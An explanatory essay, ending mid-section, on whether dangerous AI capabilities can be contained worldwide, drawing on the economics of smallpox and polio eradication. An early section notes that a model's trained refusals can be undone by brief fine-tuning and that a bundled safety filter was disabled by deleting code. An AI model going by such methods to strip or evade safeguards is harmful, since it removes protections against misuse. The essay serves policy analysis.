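# Can dangerous AI capabilities be contained globally, or only suppressed locally?

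## What would it mean to contain an AI capability everywhere?

A country that has eliminated an infectious disease may still have to vaccinate against it, because travellers can bring it back from places where it survives. Vaccination can stop once the disease is gone everywhere. The United States had been free of smallpox for decades before the virus disappeared worldwide in the 1970s, but the country kept paying for vaccination for much of that time. Scott Barrett's *Eradication versus control* (2004) estimates that worldwide eradication saves the United States about $150 million a year in vaccination costs.

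Governments now face a comparable choice over AI models that can help people mount cyberattacks or make biological weapons. Each government can try to limit the harm at home, which takes constant effort, or governments can try together to keep such models, and perhaps the ability to build them, away from dangerous people in every country. Containing the capability everywhere is harder, and whether it is possible at all depends a good deal on what "containing" means.

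Barrett's distinctions between suppressing, eliminating and eradicating a disease are useful here. Suppression is a public policy that holds an infection below the level it would reach if people only protected themselves individually. Barrett calls this "control", but in AI that word usually refers to influencing how a system behaves, which is how *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it. Elimination is suppression strong enough to end the disease's spread in one country or region while it survives elsewhere, which requires each infection there to lead, on average, to no more than one other. Eradication is elimination everywhere at once, after which the protective measures can stop. A single country can suppress or eliminate a disease alone, but eradication depends on the place where conditions for it are worst.

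Global containment, the nearest AI equivalent of eradication, means keeping a dangerous capability from everyone outside a small set of authorised holders, everywhere and indefinitely. Suppression also carries over easily to AI. A bank that patches its software every week is practising it. Elimination is harder to apply, because even if a country banned a downloadable model and enforced the ban perfectly, its power stations would still be exposed to anyone abroad who ran the model and had an internet connection.

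### Weights, safeguards and dangerous capabilities

The AI models behind today's chatbots consist mainly of a very large set of numbers called model weights. Training adjusts these weights, which determine how the model turns an input into an output. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, puts the weights of the leading downloadable models at about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary external hard drive. Barnett also notes that training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, but a cluster of only a few can run it.

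The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights private and lets users reach the model only through the developer's service, while anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model. Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. Some open-weight models are small enough to run on a personal device.

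Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from helping with harm. Developers train models to decline harmful requests, and they filter the models' inputs and outputs. They can also monitor how customers use the service, check their identities and ban those who misuse it. Most of these safeguards work only because the developer controls users' access to the weights. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, stresses that a developer permanently loses the power to monitor users or withdraw a model once it releases the weights.

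Trained refusals are copied along with the model file, but they are easy to remove. According to UK AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, a few dozen examples and some minutes of further training can undo even safeguards trained to resist tampering. Filters shipped alongside a model are weaker still. Users of early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion could switch off its safety filter by deleting a few lines of code, as Anderljung and Hazell (2023) note in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*. Removing harmful material from the training data, so that the model never learns it, is more promising. In joint research with EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, UK AISI found this more than ten times as effective against malicious retraining as defences added later. But this amounts to building a model without the capability, rather than safeguarding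 a capability that has been released.

Here, a capability is dangerous if it lets many more people cause harm on a large scale. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, give the example of Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities. Attacks that sophisticated have so far needed a state or very skilled operatives, and the three authors fear that AI will let small groups carry them out.

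Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* distinguishes at least two parts of hacking skill, finding a weakness in software and developing an exploit, which is a working way to attack through that weakness. Models have improved quickly at cyber tasks overall. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that they progressed from apprentice-level tasks in 2023 to completing some in 2025 that typically require ten years' experience. AISI also tests models on simulated company networks, including one that requires a 32-step attack across about 20 machines. AISI estimates this attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The simulated networks have no active defenders, so a good score overstates how well the model would do against a well-run target.

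UK AISI reports that models now outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended biology questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 as a precaution, because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

Containment has to achieve more against software exploits than against toxin designs. An exploit is itself software, and an attacker with a good one may need little else. To do harm with a toxin design, someone must still obtain the ingredients, make the substance and spread it. Anderljung and Hazell observe that existing chemical weapons controls work largely on those physical steps, so governments have some checkpoints for toxins that don't depend on controlling AI.

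### A file, the ability to remake it, or the ingredients

Containing a dangerous model can mean containing one particular weights file. This requires preventing theft, leaks and publication, which is mostly the responsibility of the company that trained the model.

The proposal may instead concern the ability to produce an equivalent model. This is much broader, because another developer can reach the same capability without touching the original file. Guarding the file protects against theft and careless leaks, but it doesn't stop competitors from building their own model.

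A proposal may also target the ingredients of a capability, which Anderljung and Hazell list as computing hardware, insights about algorithms, data and talent. Each would need its own kind of policing, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) treats them separately, with export controls for chips, company security and rules on release for weights, and secrecy for algorithms and data. Inspectors can count chips because they are physical objects, but a training method is an idea, and skilled people can change jobs. All of these ingredients also go into harmless models, so a policy aimed at them affects much more than the dangerous ones.

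A capability can become publicly available even if the file containing a closed model's weights stays secure. In February 2026, the American company Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, a closed-weight model. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with open weights, followed in June. UK AISI gave both models 70 narrow cyber tasks, each testing a specific skill such as reverse engineering or cryptography, and found that they performed comparably at all four levels of difficulty. Because GLM-5.2 has its own weights, perfect security around Anthropic's file would not have kept that level of skill on those tasks out of public hands for more than about four months.

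On the longer simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, an older model from November 2025. The result also doesn't show that anyone has matched Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026 and one of two models that made some of the largest jumps in hacking skill AISI had recorded. A later Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3, beat GLM-5.2 in a joint British and American test but still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive cyber tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Keeping a model's weights private can therefore preserve the lead of the most capable models for some time, while capabilities just below that level become available to everyone.

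Barnett proposes acting before the dangerous model exists. A training run on tens of thousands of chips is fairly conspicuous, while a finished model can run on a few chips that are easy to miss. He therefore considers training much easier to restrain than use of the finished model, at least while training still requires that much hardware.

### Denial to whom, and for how long

Proposals also differ in their aim, and people who argue about containment often have different aims in view without noticing.

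The most demanding form of containment is permanently denying a capability to everyone unauthorised, which is what global containment means in full. In the strictest version, nobody is authorised. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would ban every party from building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and require each party to prevent anyone within its borders from building it. For a capability that already exists, permanent denial fails the first time an equivalent model becomes available to the public, even if containment had worked for years.

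A narrower aim is to deny the capability only to terrorists and criminals. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "rogue actors", which for them also includes small pariah states. They consider it implausible that AI companies could keep out a superpower's spies, and instead ask for security that would stop a well-funded terrorist organisation or an employee with an ideological motive. Under this aim, rival great powers may have the capability too, but if a company in one of them publishes its model's weights, terrorists can download them. Fewer people have to be kept out, but most of the difficulty remains, because every developer able to build such a model still has to keep it closed.

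Delay is a still weaker goal, which a restriction achieves if defenders are ready by the time the capability spreads. Suppose a company withholds a model that is very good at finding software flaws, and an open-weight equivalent appears a year later. The restriction has failed to deny others the capability permanently, but the delay may have been long enough if the owners of vulnerable software spent the year fixing those flaws.

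Delay helps only if it mainly affects attackers, and *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) explains why it may not. A state agency or an organised criminal group may be able to steal the weights, buy access through an intermediary, use a comparable foreign model, or distil the withheld model by training another model to imitate its answers. Ordinary defenders will mostly just wait, so a restriction can delay them more than the sophisticated attackers it was meant to stop.

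### Where the comparison with disease is loose

Unlike the campaign against smallpox, a campaign to contain open-weight AI models would have to work against strong demand for them. Nobody owned smallpox or made a living from it, but AI models have owners who profit from them and users who want them. Some of the most worrying skills also have defensive uses. The ability to find a flaw in a program, for example, helps an engineer fix it as much as it helps an intruder exploit it. Open-weight models also offer privacy, low prices and the freedom to adapt them. UK AISI estimated that one of its long simulated attacks cost about $85 to run on Opus 4.6, compared with $46 on GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro, both Chinese open-weight models.

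Containing an AI capability also differs from eradicating a disease because success would not automatically allow the protective effort to stop, which is the great attraction of eradication in Barrett's account. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026) describes how Anthropic, on finding how well Mythos Preview could exploit serious software flaws, kept the model but limited access to selected defenders under a programme called Project Glasswing. Global containment would make that sort of arrangement permanent. The closest parallel in the history of disease is the stock of smallpox virus that two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, still hold under international supervision. Containing a model would be somewhat harder, because its authorised holders would use it every day, while the laboratories keep their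 virus locked away. Somebody would have to keep guarding the copies and watching for new ones.

### Nonproliferation or adaptation

Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Schmidt (former chief executive of Google) and Wang (a technology executive) argue for nonproliferation, one of the two main positions on what to do. They say states should track advanced chips, secure model weights and require safeguards to keep weaponisable AI from rogue actors, much as states have done with fissile material. They believe attackers have the advantage over defenders both in biology and in attacks on critical infrastructure, so wide access to such models would do more harm than good.

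In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner accepts that the danger is real but argues that any given level of AI ability quickly becomes cheaper to reproduce, so controls meant to deny access indefinitely would become more invasive and less effective over time. She proposes that governments use the time before a capability spreads, which she calls an "adaptation buffer", to build up defences.

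Toner's position and that of Hendrycks and colleagues are closer than their labels suggest. Toner reads Hendrycks and colleagues as wanting to prevent the spread indefinitely, yet they write that nonproliferation "is not a permanent solution to malicious use" and value it for the time it gives societies to become more resilient. Toner favours limited restrictions that give societies longer to adapt, and concedes that if AI advances very quickly, adaptation may not avert a catastrophe. Both sides want more time, but they disagree about how much restrictions can provide and how intrusive those restrictions would have to be. Hendrycks and colleagues want to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Toner thinks export controls might limit how many players can build the giant clusters that train the most advanced models, but sees no use in them against someone with eight chips in a basement.

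## When is it worth ending a danger everywhere instead of keeping it down?

Neither Hendrycks and colleagues nor Toner expects restrictions on dangerous AI to end the danger permanently. Governments have had a real chance to end a few infectious diseases permanently. In *Global Disease Eradication* (2003), Barrett models when governments should try to do this and when they can be expected to succeed. He starts with how an infection spreads, then works out what each country would choose to do about it.

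### How many people have to be immune

The basic reproduction number, written R₀, is the average number of people whom one infected person infects when nobody around them is immune. If R₀ is 6, one case leads to 6 more, then 36, then 216. Vaccination slows the spread because some of the people an infected person meets can no longer catch the disease. If a share p of the population is immune, each case leads on average to R new cases, where

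R = (1 − p) × R₀

An outbreak dies out once R falls below 1. Setting R equal to 1 and solving for p gives the critical share of the population that must be immune:

critical share = 1 − 1/R₀

Polio has an R₀ of about 6, so the critical share is 1 − 1/6, or 83%. At that level, five of the six people an infected person would otherwise have infected are immune, so each case produces only one more. For a disease twice as contagious, the critical share is 1 − 1/12, or about 92%. (Measles can be even more contagious.) Doubling R₀ raises the target by about eight percentage points, but it halves the share of people a country can miss, from one in six to one in twelve. The people still unvaccinated at that stage tend to be the most expensive to reach. Miller, Barrett and Henderson, in *Control and Eradication*, mention people in remote areas, migrants and the homeless.

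Barrett gets this formula by assuming that people mix evenly, that the vaccine always works and that R₀ is the same in every country. In practice, R₀ depends on local conditions such as crowding, which is partly why smallpox was harder to eliminate on the Indian subcontinent than in Africa. No vaccine works every time, so a country has to vaccinate more people than the formula gives.

People won't reach the critical share on their own if vaccination has any drawback, even a small risk of a bad reaction. As more people become immune, an unvaccinated person's chance of infection falls towards zero, while the drawback of vaccination stays the same. At some point before the critical share is reached, the next person will prefer not to get vaccinated. Governments can raise vaccination to the critical share through public programmes, but a similar problem then arises between governments.

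To eradicate a disease, every country where it circulates has to reach the critical share. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the immune shares in N countries, the condition is

min(p₁, p₂, …, p_N) ≥ 1 − 1/R₀

This makes eradication a weakest-link problem. Suppose nine countries of equal size get 95% of their people immune to polio and a tenth manages 80%. The average is 93.5%, above the 83% threshold, but polio survives in the tenth country and can spread from there. Botswana, for example, eliminated smallpox and then had it reintroduced from South Africa. A high average would be enough only if people mixed as freely across the world as they do within one country.

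### The eradication dividend

Eradication costs more than suppression at first, but it spares later generations both the illness and the cost of vaccinating each year's new children. The eradication dividend is the value of avoiding both. Economists discount future savings because money now is worth more than money later. At a discount rate of 3%, saving $1 a year forever is worth about $33 today ($1 divided by 0.03).

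*Optimal Disease Eradication* (Barrett and Hoel, 2007) showed that, because of the dividend, a permanently high vaccination rate is never the best policy if eradication is feasible. The best policy is either eradication or a low vaccination rate.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that holding a disease just short of eradication would cost $80 million a year. At a 3% discount rate, paying that for ever costs about $2.7 billion in today's money. Suppose also that eradicating it would cost $100 million a year for ten years and nothing after that, or about $850 million in today's money. Stopping just short is clearly a mistake, because it costs nearly as much each year as finishing and the payments never end. But a much smaller programme might still be better than eradication. If spending $10 million a year on vaccination left illness that cost only $10 million a year, the total would be about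 $670 million in today's money.

The result applies to the world as a whole. A single country can't eradicate a disease that keeps arriving from abroad, so a high vaccination rate may be the best it can do alone. Barrett therefore takes high vaccination rates in rich countries as a sign that a disease is a good candidate for global eradication, because those countries already pay most of the cost of ending it without getting the benefits of eradication.

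A highly contagious disease can still be a good candidate for eradication. Epidemiologists usually prefer to target diseases with a low R₀, because the critical share is lower. But a higher R₀ also makes it more costly to leave the disease in circulation, and in Barrett's 2003 model this second effect is larger. Timing also matters, because a campaign may be worthwhile when a disease has just emerged and fewer people need vaccinating, but not once it is established. Barrett thought this favoured acting quickly against SARS, the respiratory disease that spread internationally in 2003.

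A fair calculation has to compare eradication with the best available suppression programme. Miller and colleagues criticise two early studies of the polio campaign for comparing it with a world without any immunisation. That comparison credits eradication with benefits that ordinary vaccination would have brought anyway.

### What smallpox eradication was worth

Smallpox is the one human disease that a global campaign has ended, and the return was enormous. In 1967, when the World Health Organization (WHO) began its intensified campaign, the disease still killed 1.5 to 2 million people a year in developing countries. Barrett puts the benefit of eradication at about $1.35 billion a year and the international spending on it at about $100 million in total. That spending came on top of what countries would have paid for suppression anyway, so it is a reasonable measure of the extra cost of finishing.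 At a 3% discount rate:

$1.35 billion ÷ 0.03 = $45 billion

$45 billion ÷ $100 million = 450

The world therefore gained about $450 for each extra dollar it spent. Barrett calls this a rough figure, and it slightly overstates the gain because it treats ten years of spending as one payment and assumes the savings began immediately. If the spending is spread evenly over ten years and the savings begin only afterwards, the ratio is still about 390 to 1.

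Which costs are counted makes more difference. Miller and colleagues estimate that countries where smallpox was still spreading spent about $200 million of their own, on top of $98 million from international sources. With a slightly higher estimate of the benefits, $1.42 billion a year, they get a benefit-cost ratio of 483 to 1 for the international money alone and 159 to 1 for all the spending.

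Barrett gave a much lower ratio in 2003, about 90 to 1, without saying which costs or discount rate he used. The same $1.35 billion a year would produce that ratio with costs of roughly $300 million and a 5% discount rate, but he may have reached it another way.

The estimate of the benefits is also uncertain, because it was made by scaling up India's figures to all developing countries and U.S. figures to all industrial countries. India's benefit in the estimate is $722 million a year, but the physician Larry Brilliant, who wrote a history of the Indian campaign, put it at only $150 million. Reducing the benefit for all developing countries in the same proportion would still leave a return of nearly 200 to 1 on the international money. None of these corrections comes close to changing the conclusion.

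India gained from smallpox eradication mainly by avoiding illness and death. The United States, which already had no smallpox, gained mostly because it could stop vaccinating people. That saved about $93 million a year on the vaccinations themselves and $42 million in work lost because of vaccination and reactions to it. The country also saved about $15 million a year on checking international traffic for the disease and on the resulting delays to ships.

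### Four games between countries

Some countries may not do their part even when the world as a whole would benefit greatly. Barrett uses game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to distinguish four situations. In each, he looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no country could do better by changing only its own choice.

The tables below use invented payoffs for two countries, A and B. Each can suppress or eliminate the disease at home, and the disease is eradicated only if both eliminate it. A's payoff comes first in each pair. Both get 0 if both suppress. A country that only suppresses while the other eliminates gains 4 in every table, because fewer infections reach it from abroad.

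In the simplest case, eradication costs more than it is worth to the world:

| | B suppresses | B eliminates |
|---|---|---|
| A suppresses | 0, 0 | 4, −6 |
| A eliminates | −6, 4 | −2, −2 |

A and B each do better by suppressing, whatever the other does. Both therefore suppress, which is also the best result for the two together, so diplomacy cannot improve on it.

At the other extreme, elimination is worth so much that each country would do it alone:

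| | B suppresses | B eliminates |
|---|---|---|
| A suppresses | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| A eliminates | 1, 4 | 6, 6 |

If B suppresses the disease, A gets 1 by eliminating it and 0 by suppressing it. If B eliminates it, A gets 6 by eliminating it too and 4 by suppressing it. Both countries therefore eliminate the disease without needing an agreement.

Now suppose that eliminating alone is a loss, because the country goes on paying to keep out infections from its neighbour, but that eradication is still worth 6 to each:

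| | B suppresses | B eliminates |
|---|---|---|
| A suppresses | 0, 0 | 4, −2 |
| A eliminates | −2, 4 | 6, 6 |

This is a coordination game with two equilibria. Country A wants to eliminate the danger if it expects country B to do so, but will only suppress it if it expects B to do no more than that. The two countries can therefore stay at suppression indefinitely, although both would prefer eradication.

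The last table differs from the coordination game in one respect. Eradication is now worth 3 to each country instead of 6:

| | B suppresses | B eliminates |
|---|---|---|
| A suppresses | 0, 0 | 4, −2 |
| A eliminates | −2, 4 | 3, 3 |

Eradication would still give the two countries a total of 6, more than any other outcome. But if B eliminates the disease, A gets 4 by continuing to suppress it and only 3 by eliminating it too. B has the same incentive, so both suppress and get 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player's best choice leaves everyone worse off.

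With many countries, the dilemma is hardest for the last one still infected. Once every other country has eliminated the disease, nobody can reinfect the last one, so it can stop vaccinating for good if it eliminates the disease too. It will therefore weigh its own future savings against its own costs, leaving out the savings other countries would gain from its decision. Barrett proves that eradication can fail for this reason even when it would be best for the world and every country knows exactly what the others are doing.

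### Assurance, enforcement and payment

In a coordination game, a country will finish eliminating a disease without being forced if it is confident enough that the others will too, because finishing is then in its own interest. WHO can help by checking each country's progress and publishing what it finds. During the polio campaign, it named countries and provinces that were falling behind.

Barrett concludes that coordination would not require very much of the international system. That seems a little optimistic when there are many countries. In the coordination table above, A should eliminate only if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to do so. Suppose ten countries replace B, and all ten must eliminate the danger. If each is 90% likely to succeed, independently of the others, the chance that all ten succeed is about 35%. A would be right to hold back, and the other ten could reason the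 same way.

Assurance can't solve a prisoner's dilemma, because a country still prefers not to eliminate the disease even when it knows the others will. The payoffs have to change. In the last table, a penalty of more than 2 for failing to eliminate the disease would make elimination the better choice for each country whatever the other did. But WHO can't impose such a penalty. Its constitution lets it adopt regulations to prevent the international spread of disease, a power it had used only twice by 2004, but doesn't let it punish states that ignore them.

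Payment can work without a world authority. If B eliminates the disease and pays A 2 to do the same, A ends up with 5 instead of the 4 it would get by holding out, and B keeps 1 instead of the 0 it would get if both countries only suppressed the disease. The payment must depend on A finishing the elimination.

Some countries want to finish eradicating a disease but lack the means, a case the four games leave out. India decided to pursue smallpox eradication in 1959, a month after WHO's member states voted for it, and had good economic reasons. The attempt failed mainly because of poor administration. A country in that position needs money, staff and technical help, and a penalty would be of little use.

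### Why eradication can attract more effort than suppression

Ordinary suppression has a different problem. When one country vaccinates more people, it sends fewer infections abroad, so its neighbours have less reason to vaccinate. Economists call such efforts strategic substitutes, because more effort by one party leads the others to do less. As a result, every country vaccinates too little. Barrett's 2003 equations imply that if infections at home and abroad contribute equally to a country's risk, countries acting separately will leave a third more people unvaccinated than they would if they decided together.

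Governments could agree to vaccinate more, but each would be tempted to do a bit less than it promised, so the agreement would need enforcement. Barrett suggests making vaccines cheaper instead, perhaps through bulk purchases, because lower prices give each country a stronger reason of its own to vaccinate.

Eradication begins with the same temptation, because as other countries clear the disease, the last one faces less risk from abroad and has less reason to act. But the incentives change abruptly at the critical share, because the dividend comes only if every country reaches it. One country's decision whether to finish may therefore determine the outcome for everyone. Unlike in ordinary suppression, that country can't assume that others will make up for its missing effort.

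The same all-or-nothing quality gives rich countries a reason to pay for eradication in other countries. When Barrett wrote in 2004, measles was still killing about 750,000 children a year in developing countries, but many rich countries had eliminated it at home. Helping to suppress measles abroad would have been aid, since those rich countries were already protected and would still have had to vaccinate. Paying to eradicate it could bring them a return, as smallpox eradication did. That saved the United States $150 million a year, worth about $5 billion at a 3% discount rate. The country could have paid the whole international cost of $100 million and still received 50 times what it spent.

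Rich countries don't have to pay for everything, because poorer ones have their own reasons to fight a disease that is killing their people. Countries where smallpox was still present bore about two-thirds of the cost of eliminating it. Self-interest is a much weaker motive for eliminating guinea worm, a parasite found only in poor rural parts of the tropics, because rich countries have no vaccination programme against it to shut down. That campaign therefore depends more on development aid.

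Governments gave less than this reasoning predicts. According to D. A. Henderson, who led the smallpox campaign, all donors together gave less than $200,000 a year in cash during its first seven years. Barrett concludes in *The Smallpox Eradication Game* (2007) that success was not inevitable, even with a return of more than 400 to 1. In earlier work, he offers two explanations for governments' reluctance to pay. A country that would gain even if it paid the whole bill may still wait, hoping others will share it. The gains, though large in total, are also spread thinly across the population, so no particular group has much reason to lobby for the money.

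In 2003 Barrett stressed that some eradication campaigns would need very strong international institutions. A year later he argued that the weakness of those institutions was a reason to favour eradication, because some campaigns could succeed without enforcement, while a global programme of better suppression would probably need it. The two positions are compatible, but the second holds only if the dividend is large enough to make eradication a coordination game or to persuade somebody to pay the holdouts.

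### What has to be true for the dividend to arrive

When WHO's member states declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, their definition required infections to fall permanently to zero worldwide and "intervention measures" to be "no longer needed" (Caplan and Mamo, 2024, *The challenging concept of eradication*). Barrett's result depends on both conditions, and on countries being able to tell whether the disease has gone.

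Eradication is not permanent if the disease can return from somewhere the campaign cannot reach. Early in the twentieth century, the Rockefeller Foundation tried to eradicate yellow fever, and the disease seemed to have left the Americas by 1928. It came back because animals also carried it. A disease could also return from laboratory samples. Miller and colleagues add that scientists can now make some viruses from published genomes, so even destroying every sample might not prevent a virus from returning. AI capabilities can return in much the same way, since deleting a model leaves behind the knowledge needed to build another.

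Polio shows how easily the savings from eradication can disappear, even when eradication looks achievable. The cheap oral vaccine contains live virus, which vaccinated children excrete and which occasionally regains the ability to paralyse. A country that stops vaccinating is exposed to virus from places that still use the oral vaccine. Barrett's *Stop! The Polio Vaccination Cessation Game* therefore treats the decision to stop as a further game between countries. The advice has since become more cautious. According to *The Last Mile in Polio Eradication*, a review of the campaign, WHO's vaccine advisers recommend using the injected vaccine, which contains no live virus, for at least ten years after eradication is certified. Countries with facilities that handle live poliovirus are supposed to continue indefinitely.

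That caution is expensive. In 2004 Barrett expected the world to save $1.5 billion a year once polio vaccination ended. Sangrujee, Cáceres and Cochi were less hopeful that year (Miller and colleagues discuss their estimate). They assumed that richer countries would continue with the injected vaccine, and estimated that the cost over 15 years would be $21.1 billion if poor countries kept using the oral vaccine and $20.4 billion if they stopped, a saving of only about 3%.

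A smaller dividend can also turn a coordination game into a prisoner's dilemma. If protection has to continue after eradication, each country gains less by finishing, just as the payoff in the tables fell from 6 to 3. The argument against permanently high suppression weakens too, because it relied on the costs ending. Containing an AI model globally would have the same unending costs, so permanently high spending on defence could be the best policy available, even though Barrett and Hoel rule it out for a disease that can be eradicated.

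Countries also need to be able to find the last infections and to tell whether other countries have eliminated the disease. This was fairly easy with smallpox. Everyone who caught it developed a recognisable rash, so health workers could identify cases without a laboratory, and it spread slowly enough for them to isolate patients and vaccinate the people around them. Polio is much harder to track because many infected people have no symptoms. In 2004 health workers found polio in Sudan more than three years after the last reported case. Laboratory work showed that one type of the virus had circulated undetected for more than three years and another for nearly five, although the standard measures of surveillance quality had looked entirely satisfactory.

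## What happened when past campaigns reached the last holdouts?

In 1988 WHO's member states resolved to eradicate polio by 2000. The virus was then circulating in more than a hundred countries, and 25 years later only Afghanistan, Pakistan and Nigeria had never got rid of it. Nigeria has since eliminated the wild virus, as distinct from strains descended from the oral vaccine. Afghanistan and Pakistan have not, and the campaign has missed its 2000 deadline and several later ones.

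### Polio in its last two countries

Polio cases have been few for years but have not reached zero. According to WHO's *Polio Global update* (2026), wild poliovirus caused 176 cases of paralysis worldwide in 2019, 6 in 2021, 12 in 2023, 99 in 2024 and 52 in 2025. The 2021 figure made eradication look closer than it was. Pakistan had one case that year, but laboratories also found the virus in 65 other samples, mostly of sewage. Polio paralyses only about one in 200 people it infects, according to *Towards the endgame and beyond* (Klepac, Metcalf and colleagues, 2013), so one case can mean hundreds of infections.

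Hopes of ending polio rose again in 2026, then fell as cases climbed in Afghanistan. In July a delegation from WHO and its partners visited Pakistan and Afghanistan. Pakistan had reported three cases that year and Afghanistan seven, and WHO spoke of a "historic opportunity" to stop the virus in Pakistan (Ahmed, 2026, *WHO sees ‘historic opportunity’ to end polio in Pakistan*). By 23 October Afghanistan's count had reached 42, twice its total for all of 2025 (Xinhua, 2026, *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases*). Two weeks later, *Polio* (Herriman, 2026) put it at 50.

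Pakistan has done better. It had 12 cases by 4 December, according to Xinhua's *Pakistan reports 12th polio case of 2026* (2026), compared with 31 in 2025. But the two countries together have already had more cases than in all of 2025. In response to its 12 cases, Pakistan plans to vaccinate more than 45 million children in one week in December.

Effort on that scale is expensive. Klepac and colleagues put spending on the polio campaign at $9.5 billion from 1988 to 2013. The board of the Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI), the partnership that runs the campaign, approved a reduced budget of $786 million for 2026, according to GPEI's *Meeting of the Polio Oversight Board (POB)* (2025). If the campaign has spent about that much in each of the 13 years since 2013, the total is now around $20 billion. The ten-year campaign that eradicated smallpox cost $298 million from all funding sources,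 not adjusted for inflation.

Donors still support polio eradication and pledged $1.9 billion in Abu Dhabi in December 2025, according to Rotary's *Polio vaccination campaign*. That would cover a little over two years at the 2026 budget. Even so, WHO's director-general warned two months later that funding gaps were among the threats to eradication, according to *Wild Poliovirus Transmission Persists in Afghanistan and Pakistan* (Bukhari, 2026). WHO declared the international spread of polio an emergency in May 2014 and asked a committee to review it every three months. The committee met for the 45th time in May 2026, according to GPEI's *Public Health Emergency Status*, and WHO extended its emergency recommendations again.

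### Why the last places stay last

A campaign clears the easier places first, so the remaining infections tend to be where it has already failed. Klepac and colleagues mention remote areas, migrants, war zones, and crowded informal settlements that barely appear in the census. Undercounting is a particular problem because officials may think they have vaccinated nearly everyone when they haven't.

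India had most of these problems and still eliminated polio. In parts of the country, gut infections made the oral vaccine work so badly that children needed six or seven doses, and the virus kept spreading in places where some children had received more than 20. Health workers drew up detailed local plans to find the children they were missing, and the campaign switched to a vaccine that protected better against a single type of the virus. India spent about $2.5 billion of its own money, though Klepac and colleagues mention critics who thought some of it would have done more good spent on clean water and sanitation. Money and better methods were enough because the government wanted to finish the campaign and could send vaccinators almost anywhere in the country.

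Polio vaccines are not enough where vaccinators can't go. Four of Pakistan's 12 polio cases in 2026 were in Bannu, a northwestern district where poor security has kept vaccinators from reaching some children. Armed groups have also blocked vaccination to try to win concessions. In 2012 a Taliban commander in North Waziristan, near Bannu, banned polio vaccination there until the United States stopped its drone strikes. Suspicion of vaccinators was already high because the CIA had used a sham hepatitis vaccination drive in its search for Osama bin Laden. In 2014 Pakistan had more than 300 polio cases. In Afghanistan, the Taliban have for years restricted house-to-house visits, which find the most children.

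Refusal by parents matters more near the end of a campaign, even if no more of them refuse, because refusers make up a growing share of the people still unprotected as vaccinators reach everyone who is willing. Klepac and colleagues add that parents may resent repeated visits about a disease they no longer see when they get little help with the diseases that are killing their children. Governments can feel the same way. During the smallpox campaign, Ethiopia had only a mild form of the disease and was also dealing with a famine.

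One place's refusal can be very costly for others. In 2003 several states in northern Nigeria suspended polio vaccination after religious and political leaders said the vaccine was a plot to sterilise Muslims. Polio then spread from Nigeria to countries that had already eliminated it. Klepac and colleagues estimate that dealing with imported outbreaks in Africa between 2003 and 2009 cost $850 million. Kano, the most reluctant state, resumed vaccination in 2004 with vaccine made in Indonesia, a mostly Muslim country, because its leaders had wanted a supplier they trusted. Providing one cost much less than another outbreak would have.

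Migration carries polio between Afghanistan and Pakistan, so neither country can eliminate it alone. Afghan officials blame their 2026 outbreak on the mass return of refugees from Pakistan. Herriman reported that the virus in all three of that year's cases in Pakistan's Khyber district was genetically linked to Afghanistan. Both explanations can be right. WHO's regional director treats the two countries as "a single epidemiological block", so the success of vaccination in Pakistan depends partly on what the Taliban allow in Afghanistan.

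### Why vaccination can't simply stop

Eradicating wild polio would still leave the paralysing strains that sometimes develop from the oral vaccine. These strains spread where few children are immune, so a badly run vaccination programme can start the polio outbreaks it is meant to prevent. The July edition of WHO's *Polio Global update* (2026) shows 227 cases from vaccine-derived type 2 virus in 2025, more than four times the number from wild virus.

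Type 2 polio is also the best evidence of what happens when countries stop giving a live vaccine. The wild form of type 2 had disappeared, so in 2016 every country using the oral vaccine switched to a version that left out type 2. Children born afterwards had little protection against type 2 infection, and strains descended from the old vaccine spread among them. Health workers had to bring back live type 2 vaccine to stop these outbreaks, and in some places the vaccine started new ones. There were 448 cases in 2024. Since 2021 countries have had a more stable vaccine that is less likely to start outbreaks, and the 2026 count was 65 as of late July.

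Most outbreaks of vaccine-derived polio are far from the last wild virus. GPEI's *Polio this week* (2026) reported new findings of vaccine-derived virus in Kenya, Somalia, South Sudan and Uganda in its 25 November update. These four countries would still have to vaccinate even if Afghanistan and Pakistan eliminated wild polio now.

### Guinea worm and the price of the last cases

Guinea worm should be easier to eradicate than polio. People catch it by drinking pond water that contains tiny crustaceans carrying the worm's larvae. About a year later, a worm up to a metre long comes out through the skin, which is hard to miss. People often cool the wound in water, where the worm releases more larvae. No vaccine or drug works against it, and people do not become immune, so the campaign teaches them to filter their water through cloth and to keep anyone with an emerging worm away from ponds. It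 also treats contaminated water with larvicide.

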